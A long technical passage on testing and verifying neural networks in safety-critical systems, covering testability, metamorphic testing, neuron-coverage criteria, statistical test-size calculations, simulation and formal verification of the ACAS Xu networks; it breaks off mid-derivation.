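For rain and dirt, the team should vary the physical cause, such as the rate of rainfall or the position of mud on the windscreen, and record as many real examples as it can. Digital effects are a useful start but can be misleading. The fog in the ImageNet tests is a computer-generated pattern laid over the photograph, whereas real fog, as it thickens, hides a pedestrian at 60 metres long before one at ten. To find out whether the detector recognises an unusual pose, such as someone crouching to tie a shoelace, the team needs pictures of people in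 that pose, because an unusual pose isn't a disturbance of an existing image.

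## What makes a neural network hard to test?

Suppose the team photographs 3,000 people in unusual poses and the detector finds all of them. This result is reassuring only if a faulty detector would have missed some. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, define testability as the probability that tests will uncover a fault if the program contains one. They were writing about conventional programs, but their account also explains much of what makes neural networks hard to test.

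### When does a test reveal a fault?

Take a braking program that estimates the car's stopping distance and multiplies it by 1.5 on wet roads. A programmer types 1.3 by mistake. A test reveals this fault only if three things happen:

1. The test executes the faulty line, so the road has to be wet.
2. The line produces a wrong value. If the car is standing still, the stopping distance is 0 with either factor.
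3. The wrong value changes the output. If the stopping distance on a dry road is 10 metres, the program calculates 13 metres instead of 15. With a pedestrian 40 metres away, it rightly doesn't brake in either case. Only a pedestrian between 13 and 15 metres away exposes the fault.

If the road is wet in 10% of tests, the car is moving in 90% of those, and the pedestrian is in the two-metre gap in 1% of the tests that meet both conditions, a test reveals the fault with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0009, or about one in 1,100.

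*PIE* (Voas, 1992) describes a way to estimate the three probabilities for each line of a program. The tester first counts how often random inputs execute the line. Next, the tester alters the line slightly and checks how often the stored values change. If they differ after 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345. Finally, the tester overwrites a value while the program runs and checks whether the output changes. The tester doesn't need to know the right output, because the method only compares two runs.

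Two other properties affect these probabilities. Controllability is how easily a tester can put the program into a chosen state, such as driving on a wet road. Observability is how much of the internal state the tester can see. If the braking program also reported its calculated stopping distance, any wet-road test with a moving car could reveal the fault, making the number of tests that could reveal it a hundred times larger. Voas and Miller recommend exposing internal values, although programmers usually learn to hide them.

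Testability determines how much a passed test is worth. Suppose the team initially puts the probability of a fault at one half, and the fault would show up in a share $\theta$ of tests. After $n$ passed tests, the probability that the program contains the fault is

$$P = \frac{(1-\theta)^n}{1 + (1-\theta)^n}.$$

With $\theta = 1/1{,}000$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is 0.050/1.050, or about 5%. With $\theta = 1/100{,}000$, it is 0.970/1.970, or about 49%, so the 3,000 tests give the team almost no information.

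Voas and Miller call their remedy a "squeeze play". Testability analysis makes it unlikely that the program contains faults that rarely cause visible failures, and ordinary testing makes it unlikely that faults that often cause them remain. They had not yet established whether programmers could make industrial software testable enough for this to work.

### Why networks hide their faults

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that they exercise. In a conventional program, low coverage points to code that no test has tried. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one photograph of an empty road executes every statement. The ReLU function treats positive and negative numbers differently, but a single image normally produces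 both and therefore covers both branches.

Executing every statement satisfies only the first of the three conditions. Voas and Miller point out that a program without branches can be less testable than a more complicated one. They treat a large number of possible inputs per possible output as a warning sign, because different internal values then often lead to the same result. For example, a program that calculates a number but reports only whether it is odd will often give the right answer even when the number is wrong. A network that reports only whether an image contains a person is an extreme case, with two outputs for an enormous number of possible images.

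A tester can read every activation in the network, but this is much less useful than reading the stopping distance, because nobody knows what most of the activations should be. The detector's final scores are more useful. Suppose the detector reports a person when the score is at least 0.5, and a conversion error lowers every score by 0.05. If only ten of 1,000 pedestrians scored between 0.50 and 0.55 before the error, a tester who counts missed people will find ten changes, but one who compares the scores with the trained model's will find 1,000.

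Controllability is also lower than it seems. The tester can set every pixel, but can't easily produce a realistic image of a child stepping out from behind a van in low sun.

A failed test is also little help to developers in fixing the fault. In the braking program, they can trace the wrong distance back to the factor of 1.3, but if the detector misses a wheelchair user, there may be no single weight to correct. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists "non-separability of particular system behaviour" and the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI. Retraining with more images of wheelchairs may help, but the team then has to repeat the old tests.

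### Testing without the right answer

Human labels usually serve as the test oracle for a detector. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, that producing these labels is costly and labour-intensive. At 30 seconds per image, labelling 100,000 images takes 833 hours.

Metamorphic testing avoids labels by checking how two outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester can mirror a street photograph that is 1,000 pixels wide. If the detector reports a person between columns 200 and 230 of the original, it should report one between columns 770 and 800 of the mirror image. In general, the tester chooses a change $T$ to the image and works out the matching change $T'$ to the output. The detector $f$ should then satisfy

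$$f(T(x)) \approx T'(f(x)).$$

If a pedestrian detector's outputs for two related images break a rule that should hold between them, at least one of the outputs is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing where the people are. One such rule is that pasting a pedestrian onto an empty pavement should add exactly one detection.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe two tools that apply this idea to networks that steer a car. DeepTest transforms the camera image, for example by shifting or rotating it. DeepRoad uses a generative network to redraw the scene in rain or snow, and it exposed previously unknown faulty behaviour. In both cases, the steering angle should stay roughly the same if the road is unchanged. *DeepXplore* (2017) uses a related method, differential testing, which searches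 for images on which several networks trained for the same task give different outputs.

The rule has to be true for the images being tested. Mirroring a street moves the traffic to the wrong side of the road, which shouldn't affect whether a detector finds pedestrians but would change the correct output for a network that steers. Adding thick fog can hide a pedestrian completely, and a generative network might paint over one. Someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the altered images.

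Metamorphic testing also misses errors that the network makes consistently. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in the original photographs and 90 in the mirror images, including 70 whom it misses in both. The test then flags the 30 + 20 = 50 people whom the detector missed in only one image, but not the other 70. If the training images contained no wheelchair users, many of those 70 may well be wheelchair users. Differential testing has the same weakness when the networks learned from similar images. The pasting rule can catch such an error, because the tester knows whom they added, but only if they think to add a wheelchair user.

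### Counting active units

Since statement coverage is uninformative, researchers have tried to measure how much of the network's internal behaviour a test set exercises. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test image:

$$\text{NC} = \frac{\big|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\big|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of units, $T$ is the test set and $a_n(x)$ is the activation of unit $n$ for image $x$. In three networks that classify handwritten digits, a full test set of 10,000 images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. The measure can therefore distinguish test sets that all have complete statement coverage.

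However, neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, so a supplier's coverage figure means very little without it. Harel-Canada and colleagues scaled the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1 and measured coverage of a 121-layer network at 96% with a threshold of 0, 13% with 0.2 and 1.2% with 0.5.

Researchers then proposed many finer criteria. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that measures several of them, and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for aircraft taxiing.

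| Criterion | What the tests have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | Push each unit above a threshold |
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of *k* sections of the range that a unit covered in training |
| Boundary coverage | Push each unit above and below that range |
| Top-k coverage | Make each unit one of the *k* most active in its layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | Show that a change in one unit's sign can by itself change the sign of a unit in the next layer |

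Sign-sign coverage adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict rule from aviation software that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The finer criteria have far more targets. With 10,000 units and $k = 100$ sections per unit, k-multisection coverage has a million sections to reach.

### Does this coverage predict fault detection?

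Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage helps find faults. They used two standard attack methods to search for small changes to sets of 100 images that would make a network fail. They also added a term to the search that rewarded more evenly spread activations, which usually raised coverage. This gave them 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two that steer a car. They counted a successful attack as a detected fault.

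Across 64 combinations of network, attack method and threshold, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was strong and positive in only two, both with the same network and attack method. It was negative in 33. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images when the search ignored coverage and on 35% when it gave coverage the most weight. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

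That fall is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, although part of it is unsurprising because a search with two goals may do worse on each. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for earlier, more favourable results. The tests behind those results probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and their high coverage was incidental.

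Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, separated these effects in language models. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either altered texts that the model still got right or similarly altered texts that it got wrong. For one type of model, boundary coverage rose by 19.3 percentage points with the texts it got right and by 19.8 with those it got wrong. Across all models and criteria, the difference averaged only about 0.3 points. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but a tester could hardly use differences this small to tell which test set finds more errors. With a low threshold, one model reached 100% neuron coverage on correctly classified texts alone, so adding misclassified texts could not raise it further.

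In the same experiments, coverage reflected how varied the test inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations, so a team might at least use it to detect repetitive test images. The models processed text, however, so the figures may not hold for models that process camera images.

One of the newest criteria, neural coverage (NLC), has a more basic problem, which is that coverage can fall when a team adds tests. NLC adds up the variances of the units' activations and the covariances between them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of a unit with activations of +10 and −10 in two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, and coverage falls with it.

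NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers it, but the final value then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, the final value is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets, the value varied by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

They also object that researchers have judged coverage criteria almost entirely by their response to adversarial examples. Developers also make mistakes, such as choosing bad training settings. To represent these, Kim and colleagues used 101 "mutants", networks in which a tool had planted mistakes. The standard test images exposed 44 of the mutants. Slightly altered images, chosen so that the original network's answers stayed the same, exposed 46.

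The detector's team could use planted mistakes to estimate testability directly. It could train versions without night images, or with wrong labels for some cyclists, and check whether they fail its tests. If a version trained without night images passes, the real detector's good results are poor evidence about night driving. The team would have to train each version several times because results vary between runs. Real mistakes may also be subtler than planted ones. Even so, this method matches what Voas and Miller meant by testability much more closely than counting active units does.

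High neuron coverage should therefore count as weak evidence in a safety case. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that code coverage is also an imperfect guide to fault detection, but a developer can read an unexecuted line and work out which test would reach it. An inactive unit usually has no known purpose, so the team can't tell which street scene is missing from its tests.

### Covering the operating domain

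A report that the test set contains no images of rain at dusk is much easier to act on than a neuron coverage figure. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that measures independent of the network's structure should complement those that depend on it. The independent measures are also more convenient, because the team has to measure neuron coverage again after each retraining, while the list of conditions in the test images stays the same.

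Suppose the operating domain has ten conditions, such as light, rain, distance and clothing, and each has four possible values. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, too many to photograph. Pair coverage requires only that each value of one condition appears at least once with each value of every other condition. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions and 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values for each, so the total is

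$$\binom{10}{2} \times 4^2 = 45 \times 16 = 720.$$

Each image has a value for all ten conditions, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering every pair takes at least 16 images, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. Some pairs may be impossible, such as heavy snow at 25 °C, and the team should record why it left them out.

EASA asks applicants to evaluate the performance of both the trained model and the finished component "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" (ODD is the operational design domain). It doesn't specify how finely to divide each parameter or how many images each pair needs, though both choices matter a great deal.

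Pair coverage can miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. The detector might work for rain at night, dark clothing at night and dark clothing in rain, but fail when all three occur together. Ten conditions with four values each have $120 \times 64 = 7{,}680$ triples of values. Thirty images contain at most $30 \times 120 = 3{,}600$ of them, so a set of 30 images that covers every pair still leaves out more than half the triples.

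One image per pair of conditions is also too few to test a network. In a conventional program, a fault that depends on two settings often appears whenever both are present, so one test can reveal it. But a detector that misses 10% of people in rain at dusk will pass a test with one such image 90% of the time. The team therefore needs many different images for each pair, and the number depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out.

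Like the boxes that EASA suggests for checking completeness, pairs cover only what someone thought to list, so the tests might never include a low sun shining straight into the camera. Kim and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need a list. A second network compresses each image into a few learned features, and the tester measures how many combinations of those features the test images cover. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection, which makes it more promising than counting active units. But the second network also learns from collected images. If none of them shows a wheelchair user, its features may not represent wheelchairs, and the tester would see no gap in coverage.

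## How many tests would be enough?

A detector that misses 10% of people in rain at dusk will probably fail within a few dozen tests, but rarer failures take longer to appear. If the detector misses a share $p$ of pedestrians and the team tests it on $n$ unrelated images with one pedestrian each, it finds all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The team can rule out any $p$ that would make this result very unlikely, say 5% or less:

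$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

By the rule of three, $n$ independent tests without a failure put the failure rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 300 tests without a miss, the team can therefore claim a miss rate below 1%. To claim this for each of the 720 pairs of conditions in the earlier example, it needs about 300 images per pair. Since each image covers 45 pairs, that takes at least 4,800 images in total. To have 95% confidence that all 720 claims are true at once, the team needs about 950 images per pair.

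"95% confidence" here means that a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a detector that passed has a 95% chance of having a miss rate below 1%. A detector that misses only 0.1% of pedestrians, ten times better than required, would still fail the test 26% of the time.

ISO 21448 uses the same formula for road tests of automatic emergency braking, with miles in place of images. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that a team can't respond to a failure by just driving further. A test that allows one failure must be about $4.74/p$ miles long. If the team plans for $3/p$ miles and extends the test to $4.74/p$ only after a failure, a system exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

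### Very low failure rates

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 34 years for 10,000 running at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose system just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive.

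Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed faults as they found them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed six bugs. Extending this trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

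Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

so it has only an even chance of lasting as long again. A thousand good hours are therefore little help with a target of a million. To reach such a target, the assessor has to start with strong evidence from somewhere else, such as a simple design or a long record of similar products. This is a bigger problem for ML modules than for the programs Littlewood and Strigini had in mind. The National Academies conclude that verification of large networks has to rely on testing, because their behaviour is hard to specify and formal methods don't scale to them.

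Road targets are less extreme. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive

$$\frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so the failure-free distance for them is only about four million miles.

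Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, so a large fleet can cover the distance. But it does so after release, when the public is already exposed to the risk, and usually with several versions of the software.

### Estimating an error rate

A real detector will miss some people, so the team usually needs an estimate of its miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any true rate. If $\hat p$ is the share of misses among $n$ independent labelled pedestrians and $p$ is the true rate, then

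$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 1.8 million examples, which would take more than 15,000 hours to label at 30 seconds each. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is about 18,000 examples.

The larger figure is pessimistic for a good detector, because Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for a miss rate near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. If the true rate is about 1%, the usual normal approximation gives

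$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.001^2} \approx 38{,}000.$$

A team might hope to avoid separate test images by using the training results and a bound based on the complexity of the model. The trouble is that training chose the network to fit those images, so the guarantee has to cover every network that training could have returned. With $N$ possible networks, the 2 in Hoeffding's sample size becomes $2N$. Fifty million weights of 8 bits each allow $2^{400{,}000{,}000}$ networks. Even for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the team would need

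$$n \approx \frac{400{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 2}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ trillion}$$

training examples. More refined bounds exist but, as EASA accepts, they are often still too loose for large networks. With a separate test set, there is only one network to consider, so its size doesn't matter.

### What the calculations assume

That advantage disappears if the team uses the test set to choose the network. Suppose it tries 20 versions, each with a miss rate of 1% and so about a 5% chance of passing the 300-image test, and keeps any that passes. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Choosing among 1,000 versions fixed in advance raises the number of examples Hoeffding's inequality requires from 1.8 million to only 5.3 million. But if the team tunes the network over 1,000 rounds, each time using the test results to decide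 whether to keep a change, it could end up with any of $2^{1000}$ versions, and the same calculation requires about 350 million examples. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason to keep one test set unused until the end.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. If 5% of the test images show night scenes, the measured miss rate is about 0.2%. But if the car meets 30% of its pedestrians at night, the actual rate is about 0.7%. Adding more test images in the same proportions would not reveal the difference.

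A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 300 frames in ten seconds, but they may all show the same person, so they are closer to one test than to 300. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, regard independence as approximate at best for a monitor that repeatedly decides whether a car should intervene.

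They also warn that logs can be incomplete. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two missed interventions and two unnecessary ones. If the log recorded only "four failures", nobody could tell how many were of the dangerous kind, and they show that even deliberately cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Sometimes nobody can observe the right answer. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

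Finally, the result applies only to the version the team tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity. After retraining, a strict assessor would start the count again from zero.

Most of these problems make the true uncertainty larger than the formulas suggest, but the calculations are still useful for rejecting claims. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, defends best-case calculations on the grounds that a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly overoptimistic.

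### Not every failure causes harm

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing for emergency braking. All of them had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

One of the better-developed methods takes into account that most failures are harmless. Suppose half of all false brakings happen with another car close behind, the driver behind can't avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 20% of the collisions injure someone. Then one false braking in 100 causes an injury, because $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. The acceptable rate of false braking is 100 times the acceptable rate of injuries, so the test can be 100 times shorter.

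But the three factors have to be right for this system. If the detector mostly brakes for shadows under motorway bridges, where traffic is fast and dense, figures from ordinary driving will be too favourable.

### Simulation

A simulator can produce millions of dangerous scenes without endangering anyone. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million real ones. But even a precise simulated result may not hold on the road, so the team has to compare the simulator with real driving.

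*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a comparison with invented figures. In its example, the tester wants 95% confidence that the simulated and real estimates of the near-miss rate differ by less than two percentage points.

| Test | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the estimates agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
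| 500 real scenes | 17 | 3.4% | – |
| 2,000 simulated scenes | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 simulated scenes | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000 scenes in an improved simulator | 58 | 2.9% | Above 95% |

More simulation can't improve the first comparison much, because about 86% of the variance comes from the 500 real scenes. After the simulator passes the check, 50,000 further runs give a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. This narrow range doesn't account for the difference of up to two percentage points that the check allowed between simulator and road.

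The method is also weakest when failures are rare, which is when a safety case most needs it. If the real failure rate is one in a million, 500 real scenes will almost certainly contain no failures, so a simulator that never produces any will seem to match them. Zhao and colleagues therefore want additional evidence about the simulator's physical models and development. Betschinske and colleagues rate simulated road testing as not yet ready for this role.

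### Looking for rare dangerous scenes

Instead of waiting for a child to step out from behind a van, the team can stage or simulate the scene many times. To turn the results into an overall failure rate, it has to weight each kind of scene by how often it occurs:

$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, w_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the failure rate in scenes of type $i$ and $w_i$ is their share of real driving. Suppose one scene in 1,000 shows a pedestrian in heavy rain at night, and the detector fails in 5% of these. A tester who samples ordinary driving sees one such failure in 20,000 scenes on average, while one who tests only these scenes sees one in 20. Multiplying the 5% failure rate by the scenes' share of driving gives their contribution to the overall rate, $0.05 \times 0.001$. Importance sampling extends this idea to individual scenes by drawing dangerous ones more often than they occur and reducing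 the weight of their results to match.

The saving is a factor of 1,000 in this example, but it depends on knowing $w_i$. If heavy rain at night is really five times as common as assumed, the failure is also five times as common. The team also has to guess correctly where the failures are.

Zhao and colleagues use a model of a single fault to show how much this guess matters. Suppose the fault affects one scene in 10,000 and the team runs 10,000 tests. If the team draws scenes from ordinary driving, the tests miss the fault with probability $(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or 37%. Suppose instead that the team divides the scenes into 100 types and runs 100 tests of each. If the fault lies within a type that makes up 0.1% of driving, it affects a tenth of those scenes and the tests will almost certainly find it. If the type makes up 10% of driving, the fault affects only one in 1,000 of those scenes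 and the tests miss it with probability $0.999^{100}$, or 90%. Scene-based testing is therefore good for finding faults in rare situations, but it can be much worse than ordinary driving at finding faults in common ones.

### Evidence from before the test

The rule of three ignores everything the team knew before it started. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include some of this knowledge without requiring the assessor to state a complete set of beliefs. The assessor gives only a confidence $\theta$ that the car's death rate is below some ambitious goal $\epsilon$. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. If the test is free of deaths and $p$ is the rate the assessor wants to claim with 95% probability, the distance needed is roughly

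$$n \approx \frac{1}{p - \epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(19 \times \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

With $p$ equal to the human death rate and $\epsilon$ a hundred times lower, an assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs 69 million miles. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Deaths during the test greatly increase the number of miles the cautious method requires. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that the death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, while the classical calculation requires 5 billion.

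The same method shows how much the old evidence still counts after an update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new one needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about the new version. A team whose retrained detectors vary a lot will find it hard to justify 99% confidence. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

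The 90% prior confidence has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems without ML, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A good track record helps less than it seems to. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no prior knowledge who has seen $n$ projects all succeed should give the next one a probability of success of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier cars, each already known to be a hundred times safer than a human driver, and establishing that for even one car would take billions of miles of driving. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds another reason to be careful with high prior confidence: the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be extremely rare often turn out to be wrong.

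### Two detectors instead of one

Suppose the car brakes if either a camera or a lidar detector finds a pedestrian. Each detector must pass about 3,000 tests without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian less than once in a million, which would take three million tests to show directly.

The low failure rate calculated for redundant programs depends almost entirely on the assumption that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs, in a system that fails only when at least two fail together. At one run per second, independent failures give a system failure rate of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

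Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They explain that this can happen even if the developers never influence each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 10% of pedestrians are in fog, where each detector misses one in ten, and neither misses anyone elsewhere. Each detector misses 1% overall, so if their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. If their misses are independent only within the fog, this happens 0.1% of the time, ten times as often. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to share even more weaknesses.

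The team can look for this by counting the pedestrians that both detectors miss. Among 100,000 people, there would be about 10 joint misses if the detectors failed independently and 100 in the fog example, so the test would expose the problem. But it can't rule out rarer joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times more often than if they failed independently, yet a 100-year test would most likely never show them failing together.

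## How far can mathematical proof replace testing?

Formal verification covers every input in a set at once, so it does not miss rare failures that tests might not trigger. An engineer states a property, which is a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. A verifier then looks for an input in the set that breaks the condition. If it finds one, the engineer can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If it shows that there is none, it has proved the property, and no test within the set will find a violation unless rounding errors undermine the proof.

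### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units, and its output is their sum:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1. The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value each number can take. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method includes the case where both units reach 1 together, which would need $x_1$ to be both larger and smaller than $x_2$.

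Splitting the problem into cases removes the contradiction. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit outputs 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$. If $x_2$ is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and $y = x_2 - x_1$. Both differences are at most 1, and the two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

A ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting 0. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But each unit can double the number of cases. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the worst case for $n$ units as $2^n$ linear problems. For 300 units, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

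A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges in the example gives four squares, and simple intervals are enough to prove $y \le 1$ on each. Halving every range gives only 32 boxes for five inputs, but far too many to check for thousands of pixels. This is one reason proofs have advanced furthest for networks with few inputs.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to carry on or to make a weak or strong turn to either side. The original design stored this advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

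In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier that delays splitting ReLU units into two cases. Reluplex treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and lets them temporarily break the ReLU rule. It solves the linear part of the problem, repairs the units that break the rule, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The table shows some of the results.

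| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If it is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| The same, second version | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
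| If it is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, was false for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The property itself was therefore wrong, and proving it would not have justified confidence in the networks.

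Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the input set. For one encounter, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when each rescaled input could change by 0.01, and 4 hours when it could change by 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Then

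$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for each of $n$ such clauses and add up the results. Asking whether its output can reach $n$ is then the same as asking whether all the clauses can be true together, a famous problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A verifier that was always fast would provide one.

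This describes only the worst case, and practical networks are often easier to verify. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Reluplex can still face an exponential number of cases, but delaying the splits has worked well in practice.

### What verifiers can do now

Researchers compare verifiers every year at the VNN-COMP competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest round had 13 tools and 3,618 queries (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Three tools answered all 186 queries about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per query. In 2017, checking the first property in the table above took an average of 2.7 hours per network. Faster hardware accounts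 for some of the improvement.

Better bounds account for much of the rest. The leading tools bound each unit by a straight line instead of a fixed number. In the small network, the input $z$ of each unit lies between −1 and 1, and over that range $\text{ReLU}(z) \le (z+1)/2$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1,$$

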